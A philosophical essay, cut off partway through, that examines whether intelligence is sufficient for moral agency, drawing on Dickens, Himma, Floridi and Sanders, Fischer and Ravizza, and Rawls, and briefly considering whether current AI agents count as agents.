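# Is intelligence sufficient for moral agency?

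## What intelligence, rationality and moral agency mean

A moral agent is a being whose conduct can be right or wrong, and whom others can hold accountable for it. Most adult humans are moral agents. Newborn babies are not, and neither are thunderstorms, even when they cause damage. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. Intelligence is an obvious candidate, because the beings people excuse are often unable to think about what they are doing. Sufficient intelligence may be enough to make a being accountable, or accountability may also require something that even a highly intelligent being could lack.

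Two characters in Charles Dickens's novel *Great Expectations* make a useful comparison. Compeyson is a forger and swindler with a boarding-school education. In a chapter reproduced on The Victorian Web, Abel Magwitch, a convict whom Compeyson drew into his schemes, says that he had craft and learning, set traps that he kept his own legs out of, and had "no more heart than a iron file". Joe Gargery, the village blacksmith who brings up the novel's hero, Pip, can barely read, but he is very kind. When the grown-up Pip, who has been ashamed of Joe for years, is ill and in debt, Joe nurses him and pays his debts.

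Whether intelligence makes a being answerable for its conduct is a separate question from whether it makes a being behave well. Compeyson, in Great Expectations, bears on the second question, as far as a fictional case can. He is intelligent and behaves badly, while Joe behaves well with much less intelligence. But Compeyson is no evidence against the idea that intelligence makes a being answerable. He is answerable, which is why readers blame him and do not merely fear him. The court in the novel never doubts this either, though it badly misjudges how much he is to blame. His lawyer emphasizes his schooling and respectable friends, and he is sentenced to seven years while Magwitch is sentenced to fourteen.

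Courts also keep these questions apart. In March 2024, federal judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to 25 years in prison. A jury had found him guilty on seven fraud and conspiracy counts (DW, *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud*). "He knew it was wrong, he knew it was criminal," Kaplan said (Axios, *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison*, 2024). In Kaplan's view, Bankman-Fried regretted making a bad bet on his chances of getting away with it. He understood enough to be held responsible for the fraud, but that understanding had not stopped him from committing it.

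### Intelligence and rationality

There is no agreed definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about 70 from dictionaries, psychologists and computer scientists. One, from a statement signed by 52 experts, describes intelligence as a general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter found enough overlap among the definitions to propose their own, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In plain terms, intelligence is the ability to learn, solve problems and reach goals across many situations.

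That definition doesn't specify which goals an agent must have. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, points out that an agent needs some objective, because without one its intelligence would have no observable consequences. But the objective could be curing a disease or passing forged banknotes. The computer scientist Pei Wang's rival definition, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares with theirs, is also neutral about goals. Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment when its knowledge and resources are insufficient.

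Some older definitions of intelligence are less neutral. Alfred Binet put judgement or "good sense" at its centre, and George Stoddard's list of what intelligent activities involve includes social value. The psychologist Cyril Burt, by contrast, wanted a quality that was "intellectual and not emotional or moral", and tried to keep a child's zeal and industry out of the measurement. If intelligence already includes good judgement about what is worth doing, it comes close to moral agency by definition, and we learn nothing about intelligent beings themselves. The neutral definition leaves the question open. Very intelligent beings might still turn out to share certain goals even though the definition mentions none, just as tall people tend to be heavier even though the definition of height doesn't mention weight.

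Instrumental rationality is narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone has it insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. She fails at it when she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. It depends on how her attitudes fit together, so she can be more or less rational in this sense than she is clever. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man who wants health above all lights a cigarette out of habit. He may be brilliant, but his intentions do not fit his strongest desire. In another, a woman who wants a gin and tonic reaches for a bottle that in fact contains petrol. Her intentions fit her beliefs, though more intelligence might have helped her notice the smell.

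The encyclopedia also describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows he can do it by intending to press a certain button. If he forms that intention, his attitudes cohere. Theories that base an agent's reasons on his desires imply that he *ought* to form it, while theories that base them on what is independently valuable presumably imply that he ought not to.

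That dispute is about practical reason, the broadest of these capacities. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) defines it as the human capacity for resolving, through reflection, what one is to do. A person using it weighs the considerations for and against the actions open to her. Philosophers disagree about whether such reflection can criticise her ends or only her choice of means. If it can criticise only means, a person can ignore morality without reasoning badly when it does not serve her ends. If it can also criticise ends, the madman is reasoning badly, and better reasoning might correct his ends. Even then, he might not act on his conclusions. Wallace and Kiesewetter give the example of someone who judges that she should get back to her conference paper but reads her mystery novel for another hour.

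In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle draws a related distinction between cleverness and prudence, or practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal we have set ourselves. It is praiseworthy if the goal is noble and ruthless if the goal is bad. Prudence requires cleverness, but Aristotle holds that nobody can be prudent without also being good, because wickedness distorts a person's view of which goals are worth pursuing, so Compeyson would have counted as clever but not prudent.

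### Agents, patients and good conduct

An agent is something that acts. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, the philosopher Kenneth Himma counts people and dogs as agents but not trees, because growing leaves is not an act. In his view, only people are also *rational* agents, because only they can deliberate on reasons.

A moral agent is an agent whose conduct is subject to moral standards and who is accountable for meeting them. Himma takes this to be uncontroversial and quotes the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, where moral agents are those "expected to meet the demands of morality". Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, has reservations about that phrase. Vinit Haksar, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, also describes moral agents as accountable, as having duties, and as open to praise and blame, and Semler points out that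 an agent might have some of these features without the others. She also discusses Gary Watson, who starts from competence in moral matters. Semler herself proposes that a moral agent can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. Most of these definitions include accountability, which is the hardest part to explain by intelligence alone.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) describes a moral patient as a being that matters morally for its own sake. Others can wrong it, whether or not it can do wrong itself. A good agent is one that reliably behaves well. In the full sense, it is a moral agent who does what it should, like Joe. But people also use the phrase loosely for anything that reliably acts acceptably, and this causes trouble because the loose sense doesn't require the agent to be answerable for what it does.

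A newborn baby is a moral patient, but it is not a moral agent and does not show good conduct. A safe autopilot shows good conduct without being a moral agent or a patient. The 2025 work *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* repeats this example from the philosopher James Moor, who calls the autopilot an "implicit ethical agent". It keeps passengers from harm, but nobody would blame it for a crash or think they had wronged it. Moral agents that are not patients are harder to find, because every human wrongdoer can also be wronged, and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* notes that on the usual view all agents are patients. The best candidate is a company that cheats its customers. Semler observes that theories of group agency often treat corporations as moral agents without treating them as conscious. If a company has no welfare of its own, it can be guilty of fraud even though nobody can wrong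 it. Many philosophers would deny either that a company can be a moral agent or that it cannot be wronged.

### Himma's standard account

What does it take to be a moral agent? Himma reports a general view on which two capacities are each necessary and together sufficient.

One requirement for moral agency is the capacity to choose one's acts freely. Himma says that a being must at least be the direct cause of its own behaviour. If A injects B with a drug that makes B uncontrollably angry, B has not freely chosen what he does next. This is a minimum condition, not a full theory of freedom, and many animals would meet it.

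The other capacity is knowledge of right and wrong. Himma breaks it down into four abilities:

- understanding moral concepts such as "wrong", "obligatory" and "permissible" at least minimally;
- grasping basic moral principles, for instance that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it;
- identifying the facts that make a rule relevant, as when someone sees that pulling the trigger of a gun aimed at a person's head has something to do with the rule against harm;
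- applying the rule correctly to textbook cases, such as setting fire to someone.

Himma adds that all this presupposes consciousness, a claim that needs its own discussion.

Intelligence could plausibly supply much of the moral knowledge. Forming concepts, noticing which facts are relevant and applying a rule to a standard case are close to what the 52 experts meant by intelligence. But intelligence is an ability to learn, and a being that had never met the idea of wrongness might have the ability without the knowledge. "Grasping" a moral principle is also ambiguous. An anthropologist can master a society's taboos, down to the hard cases, without accepting that she has any reason to obey them. A sufficiently intelligent being could surely grasp a principle in this sense, but it is an open question whether it could recognise the principle as a reason for itself. Semler adds a requirement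 somewhere between these two senses, which is that having moral concepts plausibly involves being able to tell moral norms from merely conventional ones. On her view, toddlers can act but are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts.

However, intelligence does not guarantee free choice. B may be a genius and know that hitting people is wrong, while the drug drives him to do it. One could reply, with some justification, that the drug has stopped B from using his intelligence. But then B needs control over his conduct, and a high score on any test of reasoning would not show that he had it.

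Himma's conditions for moral agency do not include caring about right and wrong, so Compeyson easily qualifies. That is the correct result if the account describes who is answerable for their actions, though the omission would be a serious gap in an account of goodness.

Himma supports the standard account mainly with definitions from reference works, which are evidence of little more than common usage. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) gives the "standard" concept three conditions: rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be in a state. The rival in the debate over artificial agents is the functionalist concept, which is based on what a thing can do and does not require inner experience. Behdadi and Munthe complain that this debate has become stuck in the opposition between the two concepts. Himma's list is best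 read as a clear starting point that leaves several of its terms unexplained.

### Required, enough, and how much

A condition is necessary for moral agency if nothing can be a moral agent without it. It is sufficient if everything that meets it is a moral agent. Intelligence could therefore be necessary for moral agency without being sufficient, or the reverse.

If Himma is right, moral agency requires some intelligence, because nobody can apply moral rules without it, but intelligence is not enough, as B's drugged rage shows. Intelligence could also be enough without being required. This would be the case if any highly intelligent being were a moral agent, but a much simpler creature could also become one in some other way, perhaps through sympathy. Few people defend exactly this combination, but it is logically possible.

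This matters because the most familiar evidence supports only one of the claims. We excuse toddlers partly because they do not understand what they are doing. That is a good reason to think that moral agency requires some understanding, but it does not show that enough understanding would produce a moral agent, just as a car's need for petrol does not show that petrol is all it needs.

Many conditions also come in degrees, and some of these are thresholds, meaning that a being needs a certain minimum but having more makes no difference to its status. Voting age is a threshold, since a citizen of eighty has no more votes than a citizen of twenty. If the understanding that moral agency requires is a threshold, then Joe and Compeyson are equally moral agents, even though Compeyson is more educated. They could still deserve different amounts of blame for the same act. In *From Kant’s Fundamental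 Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant lists intelligence among the talents of the mind and holds that only a good will is good without qualification. He adds that a scoundrel's coolness makes him both more dangerous and more abominable. If that is right, coolness can increase a wrongdoer's guilt without making him more of a moral agent than Joe.

The claim that intelligence is sufficient for moral agency also depends on how much intelligence is meant. Someone might concede that ordinary human intelligence guarantees neither moral agency nor good conduct, but still hold that intelligence far beyond it would bring moral agency, or even good conduct. Examples of clever human swindlers can't refute that claim, so answering it requires an argument about what reasoning can do.

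If intelligence is not enough for moral agency, there are three main candidates for what else is needed. The first is having the right ends or motives, since a being could know exactly what morality requires and be indifferent to it. The second is experience, if Himma is right that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel emotions like pride and shame. The third is relations with others. Shoemaker, in *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed*, links exemption from accountability to exclusion from the interpersonal domain, and some philosophers go further and treat morality as a quality of interaction.

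## The least an agent needs in order to choose and act

Every moral agent must be an agent, because a being can answer for its conduct only if it can act. Himma counts dogs as agents and trees as non-agents, which leaves many cases undecided. Many things far simpler than a dog seem to pursue goals, and it is not obvious which of them act or which of them choose.

A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets colder than the temperature set on its dial. It has only one response to each reading, so it has nothing to choose between. Whether it acts is less clear. It keeps the room warm, but a person set the target temperature, and a freezing room isn't bad for the thermostat.

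A bacterium swimming towards sugar is a better candidate. As Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point out in *Defining Agency* (2009), *E. coli* cannot sense its own position, only how the concentration of sugar changes over time. These changes affect how often its flagella, the rotating filaments that propel it, switch direction. It therefore tends to end up where there is more sugar, which it needs to stay alive. This looks like a very simple kind of action, but the bacterium does not compare swimming left with swimming right, so it is hard to say that it chooses.

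Menace, which the computer scientist Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads and described in 1961, learns to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position in which it may have to move, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the legal moves. An operator takes out a bead at random and plays that move. If Menace loses, the operator throws away the beads used in that game. If the game is tied, he puts back two beads for each one used, and if Menace wins, he puts back four. Over many games the losing moves run out, and Menace stops losing. It has several options at most turns, and its past results affect which one it takes, so it comes closer to choosing than the bacterium does. But Menace is a set of matchboxes and needs a person to draw its beads, so it hardly seems to be doing anything.

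Intuitions about such cases depend on which organisms one starts from. *A hermeneutical back-and-forth between different approaches to agency* (2023) warns that people who start from human beings tend to set very demanding criteria for agency, while people who start from bacteria and other simple organisms attribute it too freely. A definition is useful here only if it gives a reason for where it draws the line.

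### Three accounts of minimal agency

Barandiaran and colleagues set three conditions, and they hold that a system meeting all of them is an agent.

Individuality requires the system to separate itself from its surroundings. A cell does this by producing and repairing its own membrane, so it is a distinct thing whether or not anyone regards it as one. A desk, a lamp and a pen, by contrast, make up a "workplace" only because somebody groups them for convenience.

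The condition of interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the active source of what happens between it and its environment. This is difficult to define. Energy won't do as the test, because a gliding bird acts even though the wind does most of the work. Statistical influence fails too, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it follow almost the same path. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on modulation, which they write as follows:

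- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since changes in the agent and in the environment each depend on both. The third is asymmetrical because, during some interval T, the agent's own state alters part of Q. For example, a diver uses her leg muscles to leave the rock before gravity pulls her down, whereas someone who slips makes no such contribution to the fall.

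Normativity requires a system to regulate its interaction with its environment by a norm of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body, but they are not actions because they have no aim. Gravity is not a norm for a planet, because the planet cannot fail to obey it. A bacterium can fail to meet its norm, because its chemical processes depend on one another and run down if the network breaks. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium regardless of anyone's opinion. A kitten warmed by its mother also benefits by its own standard, but the mother is the one acting.

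An obvious objection is that people often act against their own survival, as hunger strikers do. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer this because they allow habits and patterns of brain activity, as well as metabolism, to form self-sustaining networks with their own norms. A hunger strike might sustain a person's commitments while it destroys her body. But if any self-sustaining pattern can supply a norm, the condition becomes easier to meet and explains less. Barandiaran and colleagues also concede that the person building the model often decides what counts as a change in the conditions and what counts as just another variable.

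Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, say an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that motivate it to make things a certain way, and the capacity to process both and act on them. Andric (2014), in *Can groups be autonomous rational agents?*, sums these up as beliefs, desires and the ability to act on them. List and Pettit's simplest example is a robot that sets fallen objects upright on a table. It detects a bottle on its side, has the goal of setting it upright, and moves its levers to suit the bottle's size and position. A designer gave it that goal, which would disqualify it as an agent for Barandiaran and colleagues, but List and Pettit set no condition on where a goal comes from.

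The minimal requirements for agency don't depend on what an agent is made of. In a company, for example, the accounts represent its finances, the board adopts a target, and the staff carry out the plan to meet it. List (2021) holds that corporations, courts and states can all function as intentional, goal-directed agents in this way.

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) gives the most permissive account, which requires an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An interactive system changes its state in response to a stimulus. An autonomous one can also change its state without a stimulus, which is much less than people usually mean by autonomy. An adaptable one can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it seems to learn from experience.

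Whether a system meets these conditions depends on what they call the level of abstraction, which is the set of features, or observables, that an observer takes into account. A car buyer may record the car's previous owners and whether it has an alarm, while a mechanic records the state of the engine, and both describe the car correctly. Someone who watches Menace play a single game sees moves but no learning, so at that level Menace is not adaptable and therefore not an agent. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, and at that level it is an agent. Someone who opens the boxes and counts the beads sees one fixed rule for drawing and replacing them, so at that level Menace is not an agent.

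The table applies all three accounts to the same cases. The authors did not all discuss the same examples, so some of the verdicts are not theirs.

| Case | Individuality, asymmetry and its own norms | Representing, motivating and acting | Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | No: its target comes from outside | Barely: one reading and one setting | No: it only reacts, by a fixed rule |
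| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | In a thin sense: it tracks changes in sugar and moves accordingly | Yes, if the observer leaves out its chemistry |
| Menace | No: the operator supplies the norm and keeps it going | Doubtful: it tracks the board, but no state in it stands for winning | Yes over a tournament, no with the boxes open |
| Company | Unsettled: the account leaves collective agency for later work | Yes | Yes |

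None of the accounts explains choice in much detail. A system chooses only if the option it takes depends on something about the options, so a die does not choose among its six faces. Menace makes its first move at random, but after a thousand games its moves depend on how each of them has turned out before. This is a rudimentary form of choice, although Menace never predicts what a move will lead to. A chess program that compares the positions its moves would produce chooses in a fuller sense. List and Pettit's conditions come closest to explaining why, because a system that can represent the outcomes of its options can select the one that suits its goal. On this view, the bacterium acts with hardly any choice, and the chess program chooses even if Barandiaran and colleagues are right that a borrowed goal is not enough for action.

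### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders then call an action morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil, and define a moral agent as any agent capable of such an action. They do not include understanding, intention or feeling in the definition.

Floridi and Sanders support their view with a thought experiment set in a hospital. Through a video camera, we watch two agents, H and W, look after patients. Both respond to what they find, change course as new information comes in, and revise their procedures in light of past successes and failures. H kills a patient and W cures one. One agent is a human and the other is a machine, but we cannot tell which from the video. Floridi and Sanders think that if we were willing to call both moral agents before we knew, we have no good reason to stop calling either one a moral agent afterwards.

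They also define when such an agent is morally good or evil. An observer chooses a function that turns the observables into a number, and people use ethical judgement to agree on a limit for that number, called the tolerance. The agent is good at that level while the number stays within the tolerance, and evil if some action takes it over. The agent need not know that the tolerance exists. For a program that filters email, the number could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. For an advanced hospital thermostat that monitors patients and adjusts its own criteria, it could be the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being.

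Floridi and Sanders call the result "mind-less morality". To the objection that machines have no intentions, they answer that we can't observe intentions directly, so we should judge agents by how they play "the moral game". To the objection that machines are not free, they say that an adaptive system could have acted differently had it chosen differently. That does not establish freedom. Menace could have played another move had the operator drawn another bead, but that is chance, and nobody has shown that Menace had any control over it.

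Floridi and Sanders take the objection about responsibility most seriously, and agree that it would be ridiculous to blame software. They answer by separating two ideas that Himma treats as one. An agent is *accountable* for some good or evil if it is the source of it. It is *responsible* only if it also had the right intentional states, so that praise or blame would be appropriate. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried hiker is the source of something good, though the dog is only playing a game. Floridi and Sanders regard Oedipus as accountable but not responsible for the evils of killing his father and marrying his mother, which he had tried hard to avoid.

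Floridi and Sanders had a practical reason for this. Large teams build software from other people's components, and it keeps changing after release, so a failure may be no individual's fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* agrees that technology complicates the question of who is responsible, because artifacts shape the decisions people make with them. Floridi and Sanders argue that if the program itself is accountable, we can deal with it directly by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. They compare this to building higher banks along a river that floods, which nobody regards as punishment.

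### Does this make too many things moral agents?

On Floridi and Sanders's account, an email filter can be a moral agent, and an evil one if it loses too many messages. Yet the filter cannot reason about right and wrong, which Brey (2014) lists as a feature of the standard notion of a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that they are stretching the class of moral agents, and call this the "cost" of their approach. They accept it because the approach lets us discuss animals, organisations and software in the same terms as people.

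But it is doubtful that their threshold identifies anything moral. In one of their examples, a program like Menace is the opponent in a commercial computer game. They say it behaves unethically if it still loses after a reasonable learning period, because an opponent that is too easy to beat might hurt the game's sales, but this is a product defect. People can set a threshold for any standard they care about, and a thing meets it in the same way whether the standard concerns cruelty or customer satisfaction. Moor's safe autopilot would be a moral agent on this account if it could also learn, even though learning would not make it understand why a crash is bad.

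Another difficulty is that agency depends on the level of abstraction. If Menace is an agent only while its boxes are shut, a piece of software could lose its moral agency when its owner publishes the code. Floridi and Sanders can reply that levels are not arbitrary, because some suit a given purpose better than others, and most users never see the code of the programs they rely on. That explains why it is useful to *treat* the software as an agent, but not why its being one should depend on what its users can see. By the same reasoning, if neuroscientists could one day describe a person's brain as completely as we can describe a box of beads, that person would not be an agent at the neuroscientists' level of abstraction. Most of us would take this as a reason to doubt the test.

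In *Moral agency without responsibility?* (2020), Fritz, Brandt and colleagues want to reserve the term "moral agent" for human beings because they worry about what happens to human responsibility. They would describe what computers contribute in other terms, to do justice to both. When a hospital's software kills a patient, people need to know who approved it and who ignored the warnings. If the software counts as the moral agent, the managers can easily shift the blame to it.

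Floridi and Sanders have a fair answer to part of this objection. They treat being the source of a harm as necessary for responsibility but not sufficient, so naming software as the source excuses nobody. They are also right that we can evaluate conduct before anyone is ready to be blamed for it. Parents tell a small child that hitting is wrong long before they hold the child fully responsible. But this example helps the critics more, because parents correct a child in the hope that he will come to understand why. When we blame a wrongdoer, we can ask him to recognise what he did, apologise and change his ways, whereas repairing an email filter involves no such request. Floridi and Sanders have shown that we need a word for non-human sources of good and harm, but that word could be "source" rather than "moral agent".

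### Basic, autonomous and moral agency in AI

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) set out a more demanding scheme in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. Basic agency is the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment, and bacteria have it. Autonomous agency also requires a being to set its own goals, make genuine choices, and reflect on and revise its values. For moral agency, they start from Himma's standard account. A bear that steals food from campers has basic agency, but nobody thinks it is guilty of theft.

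Their standard for genuine choice is high. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can drink a drop of water now or later. He has a choice, but it is so small that he isn't directing his own life. This is plausible as a point about autonomy, but it doesn't show that the man fails to choose, and he certainly acts when he drinks.

Formosa and colleagues denied that the AI systems of their time had even basic agency. They argued that these systems pursued objectives others had set in advance, that large language models such as ChatGPT responded mechanically to prompts, and that they could not learn from experience in real time. They also argued that the systems lacked a body engaged with its surroundings.

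The AI agents of 2026 weaken some of these arguments. They work through long tasks with software tools, check the result of each step and change their plans when something fails. People set the overall task, but the agents set many of the intermediate goals themselves, so "responding mechanically to prompts" is no longer a good description. Learning is a harder case. The parameters a model acquires in training usually stay fixed while it works, but an agent that keeps notes on its mistakes and consults them later will behave differently because of its experience. As with Menace's beads, it is unclear whether the agent's rules have changed or only its stored information.

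The argument about objectives is weaker than it looks, because the bacterium did not choose its objective either; evolution gave it one. Formosa and colleagues also compare AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. Such people may lack full autonomy, but they clearly act, so the comparison is not evidence against basic agency in AI systems.

The remaining condition is that an agent's goals serve the agent itself, as a bacterium's do. Formosa and colleagues adopt Floridi and Sanders's three criteria, by which even an email filter can be an agent, and add that an agent seeks states that maintain it and avoids states that threaten it. That addition is the main reason their account excludes AI. An AI agent that finishes a programming task does not keep itself running by doing so, since a company pays for the computers either way. A system that had to earn its own computing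 time, and would fall apart if it failed, would come closer to meeting the condition. So the agents of 2026 have basic agency by List and Pettit's conditions, and by Floridi and Sanders's at a suitable level of abstraction, but lack it by the standard of Barandiaran and colleagues. Formosa and colleagues leave room for future systems with limited moral agency and no consciousness, a possibility that depends on whether moral agency requires experience.

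List and Pettit's conditions seem the better guide to action in general. If a robot keeps setting bottles upright however they fall, and we can explain its movements by what it detects and what it aims at, we gain little by denying that it acts. Self-maintenance may still matter to the separate question of whether anything is at stake for the agent.

Action needs very little intelligence. The bacterium reaches only a few goals in a narrow range of environments, so it would have almost no intelligence by Legg and Hutter's definition, yet all three accounts can count it as an agent. Choice needs somewhat more, because the agent has to distinguish its options and let the differences affect what it does, but a simple chess program can do this. The accounts disagree about whether intelligence guarantees agency. If Barandiaran and colleagues are right, a system could solve problems far beyond any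 human's ability and still not act, because nothing it did would affect whether it continued to exist. List and Pettit's account rules this out, because a system can't reach goals across many environments without registering the state of its surroundings and acting on that information.

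## How much understanding moral responsibility requires

Moral responsibility seems to require the ability to recognise reasons and act on them, which is more than a bacterium or a chess program needs in order to act. A cat that pushes a vase off a shelf is acting, and it may even have chosen that vase over the one beside it. Its owner might shut it out of the room, but she won't expect it to be sorry. A guest who did the same thing would owe her an apology, because he could have seen that the vase belonged to someone and that this was a reason to leave it alone. It is hard to say how much of this ability is enough, because nobody recognises every reason or always acts on the ones they recognise.

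### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

*Responsibility and Control* (Fischer and Ravizza 1998) gives the most influential answer. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person has the control that responsibility requires only if his action comes from his own "moderately reasons-responsive mechanism". The mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as deliberation or habit. They assess the process rather than the whole person because someone who usually thinks clearly might act under hypnosis.

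Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the two parts of the condition:

- *Regular receptivity.* There are possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent has sufficient reason to do something else, and she recognises that reason. These situations form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral ones.
- *Weak reactivity.* In at least one such situation, the agent also does something else for that reason, which need not be a moral one.

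Suppose you buy a concert ticket for $50. If it had been priced at $5 million, you would have seen that as a sufficient reason not to buy it, which is some evidence that you are receptive to reasons. But if you would not have seen that $6 million was also too much, your grasp of prices makes no sense, and Todd and Tognazzini conclude that you are not responsible for buying the ticket. Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interviewer who asks an agent about many such cases. The agent passes if the interviewer can make sense of the answers, given the agent's own values and beliefs.

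*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* uses two shoplifters to show how the conditions work together. The first wants to steal, though not overwhelmingly, and does so despite knowing that it is wrong. He meets both conditions, since he recognises the reason against stealing and would presumably have left the shop empty-handed if a guard had been watching him. His weakness of will doesn't excuse him. The second would have resisted only if a teenager had been reading the novel *Ham on Rye* at the café next door. He can react to a reason, but no interviewer could understand why that reason would stop him, so he fails the receptivity condition and is not responsible.

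Fischer and Ravizza set a lower standard for reacting to reasons than for recognising them because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any of them. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) discusses an objection from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who thinks this standard is too low. Mele imagines a man with agoraphobia who has not left his house for years, even for his daughter's wedding next door, but who would run outside if the house caught fire. It seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding just because he would have fled a fire. The case suggests that the ability to react also comes in degrees, and that responsibility needs more of it than Fischer and Ravizza require.

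Todd and Tognazzini think the standard for recognising reasons is also too low. Their character Tony slaps you to amuse his friends. He can see other people's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he cannot see yours that way. His mechanism passes the test, because he recognises reasons in nearly every other case and nobody's record is perfect. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. One might reply that Tony is impossible, because anyone who understands one promise as a reason can understand any promise as a reason. Todd and Tognazzini then change the case so that Tony cannot see anyone's pain as a reason but can still recognise reasons of all other kinds. They suggest that, to be responsible, an agent must be able to recognise the reason that actually applied.

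That amendment makes general intelligence less important. A chess program processes thousands of considerations about the board, but it is not responsible for anything because it does not process any of them as moral reasons. Similarly, Tony could be cleverer than everyone he slaps and still not be responsible for slapping them. On this account, intelligence is sufficient for responsibility only if it brings the ability to recognise moral reasons, including those relevant to the act. Whether psychopaths resemble the second version of Tony is a separate and partly empirical question.

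It also matters whether someone can notice a reason without help. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes research in which autistic participants could reason about an imagined situation when it was described to them, but had more trouble when they had to imagine it themselves. In one study, only 44% of the autistic participants who correctly answered a question about an imagined situation also passed a standard test of understanding another person's false belief, compared with 76% of a control group. The paper argues that some autistic people could therefore satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's conditions without being responsible for a range of their actions. That conclusion goes far beyond the evidence, which comes from puzzles and stories. The paper also reports that autistic people distinguish moral rules from mere conventions at least as well as others do. But a person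 who did not notice that a remark would hurt someone, and would have held back if told, may have an excuse for that remark while remaining a moral agent.

### Equality above a minimum

Understanding comes in degrees, but the moral agency that depends on it may have a threshold, as the right to vote has a minimum age. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, shows how people can have a status equally even if they differ in the abilities it depends on. He calls being inside a circle a *range property*. A point at the centre and a point near the edge are both inside the circle, and neither is more inside it than the other.

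Rawls holds that moral persons are owed equal justice. A moral person can have a conception of their own good, expressed in a plan of life, and a sense of justice, which is a normally effective desire to apply and act on principles of justice. People have these capacities to different degrees, but anyone who has them to a certain minimum degree is owed the full protection of justice. Rawls sets this minimum low enough for the overwhelming majority of people to meet it. A person with an exceptional sense of justice might make a better judge, but Rawls treats this as a natural talent like any other.

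Rawls was writing about justice, but his idea extends to blame, with Joe Gargery and Compeyson both inside the circle. His view that the potential for moral personality is enough does not carry over. It means that infants are owed justice before their capacities develop, but nobody would blame an infant on the ground that it will understand later. His minimum also requires more than intellect, because a sense of justice includes a desire to act on principles of justice. A person who understood every such principle but had no wish to act on any of them would not fit his description of a moral person.

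Many philosophers reject this use of range properties. Andersson collects their objections in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality* (2022) before defending Rawls. Thomas Christiano argues that if a capacity gives people their status because it is valuable, then more of the capacity must be more valuable, and ignoring differences above some line is ad hoc. Another objection, as *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* formulates it, is that if degree x of a property is enough for a certain status, some slightly lower degree is not, yet so small a difference does not seem to justify treating beings on either side of the line differently. *The Problem of Basic Equality* concludes that the whole approach must fail, though Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, reports wide agreement that it is one of the most promising.

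Andersson replies to Christiano that Rawls was asking about fair terms for people who cooperate, so the relevant capacities are the ones people need to take part. This is a good answer because it gives the threshold a purpose. If understanding matters because a person needs it to see why he should not have done something, then once he can see this, deeper understanding adds nothing to his status as a moral agent.

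Some wrongs take more understanding to recognise than others. A child of six can understand why she should not hit her brother, but not why she should not trade shares on inside information. Intelligence above the minimum needed for moral responsibility therefore matters, because it increases the number of things a person can answer for. But it does not follow that an adult who hits someone is more of a moral agent than a child who does the same.

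The objection about where to draw the line is harder to answer completely. Fischer and Ravizza admit that how regularly a person must recognise reasons is a matter of judgement, so their account has no exact cut-off. The difference between a newborn and an adult is still not arbitrary, just as midnight is easy to tell from noon even though night has no exact beginning. But a court can't leave the boundary vague, because it has to decide whether a particular defendant is above it.

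### Children

Many legal systems set a minimum age at which a child can be guilty of a crime. In England and Wales, it is 10. In *General Comment No. 24* (2019), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child encouraged countries to set it at 14 or higher, and commended those that had chosen 15 or 16. The committee pointed to evidence that the capacity for abstract reasoning is still developing at 12 and 13. It thought children of that age were unlikely to understand the impact of their actions or to follow criminal proceedings.

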